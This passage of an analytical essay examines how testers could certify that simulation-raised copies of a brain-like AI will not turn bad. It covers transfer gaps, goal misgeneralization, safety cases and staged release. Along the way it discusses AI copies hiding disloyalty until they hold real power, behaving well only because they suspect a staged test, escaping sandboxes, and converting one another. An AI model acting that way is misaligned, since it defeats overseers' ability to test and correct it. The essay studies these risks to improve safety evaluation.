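A test with one copy per world can't measure R, because the copy has nobody like itself to convert. Simulated villagers are a poor substitute, as they may be much easier or harder to persuade. So the testers would have to put many copies in one world, and Cannell proposes testing small societies of agents. But if either all the copies in a society turn bad or none do, each society counts as only one run. Three thousand copies in 150 societies of 20 would give an upper bound of about 2% on the chance that a society turns bad. Getting the bound back to 0.1% would take 3,000 societies, or 60,000 lives, at a cost of $420 billion.

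Testers can learn about persuasion for much less money by planting a bad copy instead of waiting for one to turn bad by itself. They could put 20 copies that have already grown up apart in a world together for one year, with one of them deliberately made bad. The number it converts is a direct estimate of R. A hundred such societies would take 2,000 years of experience and cost about $470 million. The result would depend on the planted copy, which might be a clumsy persuader. A society of 20 is also too small to test for a movement that needs 500 members to get going.

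To test merged learning, testers would have to simulate the developer's planned sharing scheme, including how often the copies merge and which memories they share. They can test the effects of news without simulating a society, by showing the same event to copies in separate worlds. They can't include next year's update in a simulation of today's fleet.

### Would different drives help?

A developer might try to prevent common failures by giving different copies different innate drives. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. If A and B are two methods, or here two drive sets, then

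P(both fail) = p(A) × p(B) + the covariance of θ(A) and θ(B)

The covariance is positive if the same situations are dangerous for both, and it can be negative if situations dangerous for one are safe for the other. For example, loneliness might corrupt only copies with a strong drive for company, while crowds might corrupt only copies that like to be alone. The two kinds of copy would then fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, but they expect two different methods to do at least somewhat better than one method used twice, provided the methods are equally reliable.

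This result is about avoiding the failure of both versions. For a system that needs two working versions out of three, they note, diversity can make things worse. A fleet has a similar catch. Suppose the only danger to each drive set is a common cause that turns all its copies bad with a probability of 0.1%, and that different drive sets fail independently. For 10,000 copies divided equally:

| Drive sets | At least 1,000 bad | At least 5,000 bad | All 10,000 bad |
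|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1 in a million |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1 in 4 trillion | 1 in 10³⁰ |

A developer has to know roughly how many bad copies it takes to cause a catastrophe before it can tell whether using more drive sets helps. If it takes the whole fleet, two drive sets are a thousand times safer than one, but if 1,000 bad copies are enough, ten drive sets are ten times more dangerous than one.

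The tiny numbers in the last column also depend on failures being independent, and the evidence from programs and language models gives little reason to expect that. All the copies would still share a learning algorithm and read the same news. If an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening would turn every copy bad whatever its drives, the chance of losing the whole fleet is at least 1 in 10,000, no matter how many drive sets there are.

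Diversity also costs money. Each drive set needs its own certificate, so testing ten sets would cost $210 billion, and a developer that divided 3,000 runs among them could claim only a 1% bound for each. The additional drive sets may also be worse than the first. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel's effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models alone.

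A cheaper option is to keep one drive set and raise more originals to clone. With a single original, the whole fleet has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting out bad. If the developer raises 50 copies separately and clones each one 200 times, the chance of at least one bad original rises to about 5%, but each bad original accounts for only 200 copies. If the originals fail independently, the chance of at least 1,000 bad copies is about 1 in 470 million. The 50 upbringings would cost $350 million and need no new certificate, but they wouldn't protect against an event that turns copies bad regardless of how they were raised.

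## From simulated upbringing to the real world

The failure rates so far are all for copies that live in a simulation. A developer wants to know the failure rate of copies that live in the real world, which may be quite different. The difference between the two rates is called the transfer gap. Testers can't measure it by raising more simulated copies, so they need either an argument that it is small or evidence from the real world.

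### Two bounds on the transfer gap

Call everything a copy experiences and does before its verdict its life history. The simulation produces life histories with a probability distribution S, and the real world produces them with a distribution R. The total variation distance, TV(S, R), is the largest amount by which S and R disagree about the probability of any event. Turning out badly is one such event, so

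p(real) ≤ p(simulated) + TV(S, R)

The reference test shows that p(simulated) is at most 0.1%. If the distance is 5%, the real failure rate could be as high as 5.1%. A developer who then spent $21 trillion on three million simulated lives would lower that figure to 5.0001%.

A distance of 5% takes very little. Suppose a copy makes 50,000 important decisions in 20 years, or about seven a day. Suppose also that, whatever has happened so far, the simulation's probabilities for what happens next are wrong by at most one in a million. The simulated and real lives can come apart at any of those 50,000 points, so the distance can reach

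50,000 × 0.000001 = 5%

If the same error occurs at each of the 420 million choices counted earlier, one per waking second, the errors add up to far more than 100% and the bound is useless. Keeping the distance at 5% would require a simulation accurate to about one part in 8 billion at every choice.

A different bound uses the likelihood ratio. Let M be the largest value of R(h)/S(h) over all life histories h. Then

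p(real) ≤ M × p(simulated)

If no kind of life is more than five times as common in reality as in the simulation, M is 5 and the reference test supports a bound of 0.5%. Extra runs lower this bound by the same proportion as the bound inside the simulation.

| Simulated runs, none bad | Bound if the distance is 5% | Bound if M is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 30,000 | 5.01% | 0.05% |
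| 3 million | 5.0001% | 0.0005% |

M is infinite as soon as the real world can produce a life that the simulation can't. Cannell's simboxes contain no computers, so a single real copy that uses a phone is enough. Testers can set such lives aside and assume the worst about them:

p(real) ≤ M × p(simulated) + c

where c is the share of real lives that the simulation can't produce, and M now covers only the others. If c is 1% and M is 5, the bound is 1.5%. For a medieval fantasy world, though, c is 100%.

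Taken literally, both bounds are useless, because anyone could tell the two worlds apart by glancing at a real street. They become useful only if a copy's values depend on a few features of its life, such as how much company it had and whether it gained from lying. S and R then need to match only on those features. The distance is still hard to measure. If a program has to guess whether a life came from the simulation or from reality, and both are equally common, the best possible program is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. If a program is right 60% of the time, the distance is therefore at least 20%. But a program that does no better than chance may just be badly designed, so this method can't prove that the distance is small.

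### Byrnes and Cannell on what carries over

Byrnes and Cannell argued in 2022 about whether such a short list of features exists. Byrnes strongly favours sandbox tests, but he fears that the seed code (the untrained learning algorithm with its drives) could produce a well-behaved AGI in a sandbox and a dangerous one when the developer runs it again with access to the real world. In the notation V = F(u, r), the machine F is the same in both runs, but the upbringing u is different.

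Cannell agreed that a simbox can't rescue a bad design. He compared it to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to measure progress in image recognition, but which couldn't itself recognise images. To deal with the gap between simulation and reality, he would vary the simulated worlds until they cover the plausible near futures. He thinks this is easier than simulating a nuclear weapon, where the physics has to be exactly right, because intelligence and altruism work in much the same way under very different physics. His agents would learn to help other agents of any kind, including humans, whatever those agents value. He takes people's sympathy for animals and even imaginary creatures as a sign that human altruism rests on a very general mechanism.

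The comparison with nuclear weapons also weakens his argument. Weapons designers can trust their simulations partly because they can calibrate them with results from the more than 1,000 nuclear explosions the United States set off before it stopped testing in 1992. No one has raised a brain-like AI in the real world, so there are no equivalent results for calibrating a simbox.

Byrnes questioned whether "any agent" is a simple idea. A crude animatronic robot gives him a strong impression of agency, and an AGI that devoted itself to empowering such robots would be doing the wrong thing. A simbox could easily hide this fault, because if every villager counts as a person, a copy that cares about anything with a face gets a perfect score. In 2026 Byrnes described the opposite error, an AGI that cares as little about humans as most humans care about bacteria. Testers could look for the first error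 by putting lifelike puppets in the villages and checking whether a copy ever sacrifices a villager for a puppet. The second is harder to find, because the simulation contains no real humans for a copy to ignore.

In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), an essay that includes Cannell's replies, Byrnes calls leaving computers out of the simulation a great idea for preventing escape but a terrible one for avoiding a difference between simulation and reality. Cannell replies that humans born in 2000 AD are about as well aligned as those born in 0 AD, and that any useful alignment mechanism should survive such a mild change.

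The historical record gives this reply only partial support. Most people in both periods loved their families and kept most of their promises. But a certificate is about rare failures, and their rate can change a great deal. By the criminologist Manuel Eisner's estimates, England had about 23 homicides a year per 100,000 people in the 13th and 14th centuries and about 1 in the 20th. Human drives can hardly have changed in that time, so nearly the same drives produced homicide rates that differed about 20-fold. Better medicine and policing explain part of the fall, and killing is not the same as having bad values. Still, if failures were 20 times as common in the real world as in the simulations, a bound of 0.1% would become 2%. The people of both periods also had human bodies, human parents and neighbours strong enough to punish them, and an AGI may have none of these.

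Cannell has a better answer to the worry that a copy might go mad on discovering that its mind runs on a computer. Developers would take only the design out of the simbox, not a trained mind, and raise a new copy in the real world, where it would grow up knowing about computers. That avoids the shock, but the new copy's upbringing would be unlike that of any test copy. If developers instead released a copy raised in the simbox, its upbringing would have been tested, but its reaction to the discovery would not.

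Byrnes also distinguishes between using simboxes to check a theory of why a design is safe and using them to tinker until something seems to work. A theory can predict which differences between the simulated and real worlds matter, so testers can vary those, while tinkering gives no such guidance. Cannell answers that theory would be ideal but that most progress in deep learning came from tinkering. Certification was meant to work without a theory of how drives and experience produce values, but moving from simulation to the real world requires at least enough theory to identify which features of a life can safely differ.

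### The coin at the end of the level

A video game gives the best-known example of a learner that passes every test from its training distribution but fails after a small change. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The software generated new levels throughout training but always put the coin at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies skillfully.

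Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In one game, an agent tested on a new distribution of levels passed up a coin to reach the wall. A tester who drew 3,000 levels from the original distribution would never have seen this happen. The resulting 0.1% bound on the failure rate would have been correct for the original distribution but useless for the new levels.

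Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and it would also have made the test more informative. Among 3,000 test levels drawn from this mix, about 60 would have a moved coin. If the coin later moves in every level, moved coins are 50 times as common as in the test, so M is 50 and a perfect record supports a bound of 50 × 0.1% = 5%. The 60 relevant levels alone give the same bound, since 3/60 is also 5%. The total variation distance is about 98%, so the other bound is uninformative.

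The agents had two wrong goals at once. One part of each agent chose its actions, and another, the critic, estimated how well things were going. The critic gave high values near the end wall whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through that wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases, past the place its critic rated highest. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to have a similar division, so judges who read a copy's internal values might learn about a goal that its actions don't follow.

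CoinRun supports Byrnes's fear about seed code fairly directly, because the same learning algorithm acquired different goals from two sets of levels that differed in 2% of cases. Unlike a brain-like AGI, though, the CoinRun agent had stopped learning by the time the coin moved. A copy that kept learning might learn that reaching the wall no longer earned a reward and start looking for the coin. That would help only if its drives rewarded the right thing in the real world and it did nothing irreversible first.

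Later work shows that a little variety isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. The mouse kept running to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels. In a similar maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough to put the cheese elsewhere in 1% of the levels.

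They also proved that training can fail to correct a wrong goal that only rare levels reveal. Let α be the share of levels that reveal the wrong goal, and let every level's reward lie between 0 and 1. Ignoring the cheese then lowers the mouse's average reward by at most α. If training stops once the average reward is within ε of the best possible, the mouse can end up with the wrong goal whenever α ≤ ε.

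Their remedy is to search for levels where the learner falls furthest short of the best possible score, and to train on those. With the most flexible version of the search, which was given the best possible score for every level, the learner kept the right goal in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 was revealing. A version that had to estimate the best score did worse than training on random levels in the most complicated game. Designers of upbringings could use a similar search while they improve the drives. But the trainer must be able to build the revealing cases and reward the right behaviour in them, and nobody can build a case in which a copy has real power over real people.

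### The real world goes on teaching

The comparison between two life histories has not covered what happens after the verdict. In January 2026, Byrnes added a passage to his series in which he argues that the real world, which programmers don't control, is part of the training environment.

A certificate with a 20-year horizon may therefore run out quickly. At the thousandfold speed that Byrnes considers possible, 20 subjective years pass in about a week. Testers can simulate a working life as well as a childhood, but adding another 20 years doubles the cost of the reference test to $42 billion. Those added years would extend the certificate by about a week of real time at Byrnes's speed, or about 20 years at the near-human speed that Cannell expects.

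The copies also change the world they learn from. Suppose 10,000 copies go to work in finance and replace the human traders. By the third year, each copy trades mostly with other copies, in a kind of market no one had observed when the testers wrote the upbringing distribution. R then depends partly on the machine being tested. Testers could put many copies into one simulated economy and let it develop, but they would need a model of how people and governments react.

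Byrnes worries that human-like drives may not hold up under three conditions that humans have never faced to the same degree: extreme differences in power, radically new technology and the ability to rewrite oneself. A simbox can partly reproduce each condition.

Power is the easiest to reproduce, since magic can give a copy control over its whole world. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught, and a vastly cleverer mind could find lies with almost no risk of that. But he also takes pride in being honest, and people can care about the opinion of a cartoon character who can't punish them. He concludes that some motives can survive extreme power but don't arise automatically. Testers could compare copies whose lies sometimes come to light with copies whose lies never do. If the second group becomes more dishonest each year, its members were probably honest out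 of fear.

New technology is harder to simulate, because the designers can include only the inventions they think of. Self-modification is harder still in a world without computers. The designers could add a potion that changes what a copy wants by editing its drives. It is a good sign if the copy refuses the potion, or drinks it only to become kinder. But drinking a potion is a very crude version of what an AI could do with full access to its own source code.

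### How robotics measures its gap

Robotics has dealt with a simpler version of this problem for years. A robot arm that works in simulation may fail on a real table because the friction or lighting is different. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies such conditions widely during training so that reality becomes one more variation. Cannell's varied worlds follow the same idea. But Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) note in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* that the success of domain randomisation still has little theoretical explanation. Variety also spreads the simulated runs more thinly, so M may become finite but large.

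To find out how well a trained robot performs, engineers can combine many simulated trials with a few real ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that treats each simulated result as a prediction of the real one. They run some trials twice, once on the real robot and once in a matching simulation, and calculate

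estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

The first average covers all the simulated trials, and the second covers only the pairs. If the simulator overstates the robot's performance by 10 points on average, the second average removes those 10 points.

One test used a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate. It measured how well the arm handled other objects, drawn from a set of about 120 that were mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 real trials alone, the 90% confidence interval for the arm's average score was 0.187 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 700 simulated trials narrowed it to 0.16, with over 25% fewer real trials than an interval that narrow would otherwise need. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. For another control program, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%.

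On an easier set of starting positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation didn't help. If the real and simulated scores vary by the same amount, this simple correction helps only when their correlation is above 0.5. Running more simulations also can't remove the uncertainty in the average difference between real and simulated scores, which is estimated from only 60 pairs. Badithela and colleagues ran up to 50,000 simulations for the second program, but their main method had stopped improving by about 5,000.

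Ruling out rare failures takes many more real upbringings. Suppose testers raise 60 copies in the real world and 60 partners in matching simulations, and no copy turns out badly. All 60 differences are zero, but by the rule of three, real copies could still turn bad up to 5% of the time (3/60). Without assumptions about the simulator, the thousands of other simulated lives don't lower that bound, and the testers would need 3,000 real upbringings to bring it down to 0.1%. Paired trials would be more useful for measuring common behavior, such as how often each copy lies.

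Pairing is also harder for whole lives than for trials with tomatoes. Two copies that start identically may develop differently after one chance remark, which lowers the correlation. Badithela and colleagues dealt with a smaller version of this problem by averaging many simulated attempts from slightly different starting positions. Doing the same here, with ten simulated copies for each of 60 real ones, would cost about $4.2 billion.

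More recent methods get more information from each real trial, but they still need real trials. Mahboob and colleagues use simulators to decide how much weight to give each real result, much as a gambler bets more when the odds look good and the uncertainty is low. The simulator can be wrong about the world as long as its errors leave some useful signal. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, turn this approach into bounds that remain valid whenever the tester decides to stop. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the simulator's error at every state a machine can be in, but a childhood can't be described by a handful of numbers, as a machine's state sometimes can.

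Engineers can also settle for a simulator that only ranks designs in the right order. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations between simulated and real scores on four tasks, with slightly higher scores in the simulator. That bias does no harm when engineers are choosing the better of two robots, but it would hide failures in a safety certificate.

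Testers could try this on upbringings fairly cheaply. Two teams would build simboxes independently, one a fantasy world and the other a modern town with computers. Each team would raise 100 small learners with each of 20 drive sets, some of them deliberately poor. At $7,000 per learner, raising all 4,000 would cost $28 million. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a suitable score, which penalises a simulator for ranking two designs in the wrong order, in proportion to the real difference between them. If the drive sets that do worst in the fantasy world also do worst in the town, Cannell's claim that altruism generalises gains some support. If the order changes, there is little reason to expect results from either world to hold in ours.

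### What a safe real trial would look like

Eventually, someone has to raise a copy in the real world. A cautious developer might start with a small learner in a robot body, living with a family and running no faster than a human. The learner would have no network connection, no access to its own code and no way to copy itself. Giving 60 such learners 5,000 hours of human company each would take about 150 person-years of full-time work, and a 20-year upbringing could not be sped up as it could in simulation.

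The trial can also cause the harm it is meant to detect. If the real failure rate were 5%, the 60 families would raise three bad copies on average. The restrictions are meant to limit the damage those three could do, but they also remove the freedom and power a working copy would have. Byrnes mentions attempts to raise wolves and chimpanzees in loving human homes, which often end with somebody badly injured. A young chimpanzee is weaker than its keepers, so they can learn little from its peaceful early years about how it will behave as an adult.

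A developer could instead cross the gap in smaller steps, from the fantasy world to a modern simulation, then to a restricted life in a real home, and then to a real job with limited authority. The total variation distance from the first stage to the last is at most the sum of the distances between neighbouring stages, so testers can compare neighbouring stages to find where behaviour changes. If copies in the modern simulation lie twice as often as those in the fantasy world, knowledge of computers is probably part of the problem, and the testers learn this before any copy enters a home. Byrnes warns that testing copies that understand computation is risky, because they might work out how to escape. However many stages the developer adds, the last one can't include a copy strong enough to overpower everyone.

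### The deployment that nobody can rehearse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, made a general form of this argument in 2022. While an AI is too weak to defeat humanity, it may behave well only because it is too weak. The first time it is strong enough, the situation is no longer a test, and if the AI is hostile, nobody gets to try again. The term c in the bounds includes every life in which a copy gains decisive power over the real world, because no trial contains such a life.

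Cannell's closing choice is the natural reply. A copy that finds the decisive magic believes it can rule its world forever, so the choice is real to it. This is a good reply for a copy that has never heard of simulations, but a copy raised in the real world has probably read about simboxes, including this test. It might behave well because it suspects that its new power is another staged choice, then stop once it is sure the power is real.

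Developers can also point out that power usually arrives gradually. A copy might manage a shop, then a company, then a large part of an economy. Its behaviour at each level is evidence about the next, so developers can look for a trend. Suppose copies ruling 100 simulated people turn bad 0.1% of the time, those ruling 1,000 people 0.2%, and those ruling 10,000 people 0.4%. If the rate keeps doubling with each tenfold increase, it reaches about 26% for a copy that rules 10 billion. A flat trend would be much more reassuring, although neither trend rules out a sudden change at a level nobody has tested. Byrnes expects the time between the first impressive brain-like AGI and one that could take over may be short, perhaps too short to collect such evidence.

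In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut accepts that training can't cover every situation. He proposes that agents learn to notice when a situation is unfamiliar, do something safe and ask for help. A copy that stopped to ask before using decisive power would not need to have rehearsed using it. So far, detecting unfamiliar situations has proved difficult. In an experiment with the game CoinRun, established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. Simply asking with some small probability at each step did better, because an agent that had missed the coin and kept wandering eventually asked. Plaut points out that this works only because chasing the wrong goal does no harm in that game. He also concedes that a misaligned agent might avoid asking, so he proposes caution as part of training rather than as a way to catch bad agents later.

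A developer could also promise that no copy will ever have more power than the test copies had. The certificate would then need a ninth item, a limit on authority, and would lapse if anyone exceeded it. The limit would have to apply to the fleet as well as to each copy, because 10,000 copies that each run one shop could together control a country's food supply.

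## Combining the test results with other evidence in a safety argument

Before a developer can use a bound on the failure rate to justify a release, someone has to argue that the bound is low enough for the planned use, that it applies to the copies on sale, and that the tests behind it were sound. Engineers set out this kind of reasoning in an assurance case, which they call a safety case when the claim is about safety.

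### The parts of an assurance case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and that carmakers and healthcare providers later adopted them. A safety case begins with a main claim. An argument breaks this claim into smaller ones, and evidence supports the smallest. Engineers also record each doubt, or defeater, beside the step it threatens, and either answer it or acknowledge that it is still open.

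For the reference test, the top claim might be that a copy raised according to the developer's plan and working under a stated limit on its authority has at most probability p of becoming willing to deceive its overseers within 20 years. The 3,000 good runs directly support only a much narrower claim, that the judges would flag few copies raised in the simulated worlds. Inferring the top claim from the narrower one requires at least seven assumptions.

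| Assumption | Evidence for it | A doubt that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The runs are nearly independent | Many separately built worlds | One culture can corrupt every copy raised in it |
| The judges recognise bad copies | Tests on deliberately bad learners | Natural failures are harder to spot |
| The testers counted every run and design | An outside body's records | The developer hid 19 failed designs |
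| Simulated lives match real ones wherever it affects values | Comparisons between simulators, and a few real upbringings | Copies behave differently once their power is real |
| The definition of bad covers the harms that matter | Outside review | A copy never lies but is openly cruel |
| The copies on sale have the tested design | Version records | Someone adjusted a drive after the test |
| Copies don't corrupt one another | Societies with a planted bad copy | A movement starts once the fleet is large enough |

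If a reader is 95% confident in each of the seven assumptions above, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all seven hold is about 70%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks that also has seven parts, and finds that a reader would have to be 99.3% confident in each part to be 95% confident in the whole fragment.

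### How 0.1% becomes 12%

Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that the failure rate is at most p. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out how likely the next failure could be, given only that belief. If the engineer is right, the rate could be as high as p. If the engineer is wrong, nothing rules out a rate of 100%. With x for the doubt, the worst case is

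(1 − x) × p + x × 1 = x + p − xp

If an engineer has 5% doubt that the true failure rate is below p, the worst-case probability of failure is more than 5%, however small p is. To claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the engineer would have to be 99.91% sure that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000.

The reference test needs this correction on top of the ones from earlier sections:

| Correction | Why the bound changes | Bound |
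|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 independent runs, none bad | 0.1% |
| Grouped runs | With 30 world families and a correlation of 0.1, the runs count as about 275 | 1.1% |
| Missed failures | The judges catch only half of the bad copies | 2.2% |
| Transfer gap | A total variation distance of 5% is added | 7.2% |
| Doubt about the argument | There is a 5% chance that some assumption is badly wrong | 12% |

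A test with no failures in 3,000 lives therefore supports a claim of about 1 in 8. Only the number of runs comes from the test. The other four inputs are illustrative, and the 5% transfer distance may be much too low, since the distance between a medieval fantasy world and a modern city could be close to 100%.

The 5% doubt about the assumptions is separate from the 5% left over in "95% confidence". When a statistical bound is wrong through bad luck, the true rate is usually only a little above it, so the calculation leaves out this kind of error. A false assumption is more dangerous. For example, if the judges can't recognise disloyalty at all, the true rate could be anything.

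To find out which correction is most worth reducing, one can remove each in turn.

| Improvement | Final figure |
|---|---|
| None | 11.8% |
| Judges who catch every bad copy | 10.8% |
| A new world for every run | 9.9% |
| Three million runs, each in a new world, with perfect judges | 9.8% |
| No doubt about the argument | 7.2% |
| No transfer gap | 7.1% |

Removing the transfer gap would help slightly more than removing the doubt about the argument. Raising three million copies would cost $21 trillion and help less than removing either one. If a developer could remove both, the figure would be 2.2%, and the best investment would then be new worlds, which would lower it to 0.2%.

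### Arguing from people and arguing from a theory

Byrnes distinguishes two arguments that an AI with human-like social drives would behave well. The easy and reliable one is that the AI falls within the human range in every respect, so whatever is true of people is true of it. Developers could then draw on what is already known about billions of human lives, which is far more evidence than any simbox will produce.

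He doesn't expect this argument to be available, because an artificial learner will probably differ from people in its body, the company it keeps, its size and its imperfectly copied drives. He suggests neuroscientists might realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social behaviour. Being like humans in most respects, as chimpanzees are, isn't enough, because the argument gives no way to tell which of the remaining differences are harmless.

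The second argument, which he calls hard and fraught, starts from an understanding of how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions. Engineers could use it to work out what an unusual learner would become, even if no person had ever been like it.

Nobody has this understanding yet, but simulated upbringings could test parts of it. Suppose a theory predicts that doubling the drive for approval will halve the rate of lying among copies with attentive caregivers and leave it unchanged among isolated ones. The testers can check this by raising a few hundred small learners. A theory that passes many such tests, including some that rival theories would fail, gives a reason to trust the argument as a whole. It also identifies which features of a life shape values, and therefore where the simulation has to match the real world. So progress on theory could reduce both of the largest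 corrections.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, would add little as another way to catch bad copies. If it raised the share caught from 50% to 90%, the final figure would fall only from 11.8% to 10.9%. It would help more by showing why the good copies behave well. A copy may keep its promises because it cares about other people or because it expects to be caught if it breaks them, and only the first motive is likely to last if the copy gains great power. If internal readouts showed that motive in nearly every copy, the transfer gap would be less worrying. But the readouts would have to be reliable, and in the auditing experiments described earlier, tools for reading internal states did worse overall than the best conversational tools. Byrnes doubts that interpretability and sandbox tests would be enough, even together.

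### Releasing a few copies first

A developer can also begin with a small release and expand it as long as no failures occur. Bishop and his co-authors showed in 2011 that a record of use without failures can reduce doubt quickly. In one example, an expert is 95% sure that a system fails at most 1 time in 2,000. The worst-case probability of failure is 5% at first, but it falls to 0.23% after ten uses without a failure and to 0.07% after 100. The drop is fast because the worst case at the start is a system that always fails, and a single success rules that out.

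We can apply the same formula to the reference test, starting from 95% belief that the failure rate is at most 7.2%. Here, each use is one copy raised in the real world.

| Good real upbringings | Worst-case chance that the next copy is bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8% |
| 1 | 8.4% |
| 5 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 7.4% |

Five real upbringings thus remove nearly all the effect of the doubt. They can't bring the figure below 7.2%, because the developer has expressed no belief about lower rates. A lower figure requires a stronger starting belief, such as some confidence that the design never fails. Bishop and colleagues think an expert might reasonably have such confidence in a very simple program, but it would be hard to justify for a learner with billions of parameters.

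The formula is also valid only if someone recognises every failure. Watching five copies behave well in a family home does not reduce the doubt that copies hide their disloyalty until they have power, because disloyal copies would behave well there too. Real upbringings are good at ruling out obvious, unexpected failures, such as a drive that misfires whenever the learner sees a real human face.

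*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the general method, conservative Bayesian inference, which takes all the prior beliefs that fit the available evidence, updates each one on the test results, and keeps the most pessimistic answer. This avoids the flat prior used earlier, which few experts would defend, but the result still depends heavily on the starting beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) revisits the estimate that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they meet a safety target. The method reduces this to 69 million miles, but only for someone who is already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than the target.

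Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turned the method into a rule for expanding a fleet. The developer first states how sure it is that the system will never cause a mishap. The rule then gives a confidence horizon, the amount of further operation that is likely enough to be free of mishaps. For 95% confidence, the requirements are:

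| Further operation, compared with the clean record so far | Initial confidence needed that no mishap will ever happen |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as much | 50% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| 5 times as much | 92% |
| 100 times as much | 95% |

The clean record contributes a lot when the next step is small and almost nothing when it is large. If a developer is 92% sure and its copies have worked for 100 copy-years without causing serious harm, it can allow 500 more. With a constant number of copies, those 500 copy-years last five times as long as the first 100 did. If the developer adds copies at a steady rate throughout, they last only about 1.45 times as long, because more copies are using up the allowance.

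The rule treats mishaps in different periods as independent and equally likely. They aren't independent if all the copies in a fleet read the same news, and they aren't equally likely if the copies gain authority over time. Staged release also leaves the public to find the failures that the tests missed, so the early copies need limits strict enough that a bad one can't do irreversible harm.

Poor records can also distort the calculation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a car's safety monitor whose log records each failure but not whether the monitor braked needlessly or missed a real danger. They found that even an analyst who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A log of copies' misconduct should therefore record whether a copy misunderstood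 an order or lied.

### Proving that each action is safe

A rival programme leaves the AI's values aside and tries to prove that its actions are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes three components: a mathematical model of how actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's output meets the specification. In a strict version, the AI proposes plans from inside a sealed system, and only those with a valid proof are let out. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

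Testing a single copy isn't enough because a brain-like learner keeps changing after its test. Having a verifier check every new plan would solve this problem. It wouldn't matter what the learner had come to want since the last plan, so even a copy with terrible values could do useful work.

The difficulty is writing the model and the specification. For a plan to balance an electricity grid, engineers can describe the relevant physics and define a blackout. But a copy that manages a company deals with people all day, and proving that its next email is harmless would require a model that predicts what the readers will do. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real thing, so formal guarantees have a transfer gap too. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the approach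 with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, but nobody has produced such a guarantee for an AI that acts freely in the world.

The two approaches could still work together. A developer might let copies handle ordinary tasks with only a certificate, but require a proof before any copy changes the settings of a power station.

### What aircraft and reactors are approved on

Because no test can show the one-in-a-billion failure rate that aviation requires, Western regulators don't ask for statistical evidence about design faults. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini explain that a manufacturer instead has to show that it followed good-practice guidelines, such as DO-178C, in designing and checking the software.

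How much does good practice prove? If a development method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds on the next at

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes in ten trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 92% chance that the next trial will succeed. Brain-like AI has had no trials, so the rule gives 50%, which is uninformative. A developer could easily copy aviation's paperwork, but it would still lack the decades of flights that support aviation's methods.

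Approval can also be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. They calculate the risk of an early flight on a new aircraft by asking how bad things could be if the safety claim is false. Suppose regulators are 99% sure that the chance of catastrophe is at most 1 in a billion per flight, and certain that it is no worse than 1 in 1,000. The bound on the risk is then

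0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the official claim. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so an even stricter claim held with the same confidence would make no difference. Limiting how bad the failure could be would help a great deal. In the reference test, if the developer could show that at most 20% of copies would turn bad even if its argument were wrong, the final figure would be 7.8% instead of 11.8%.

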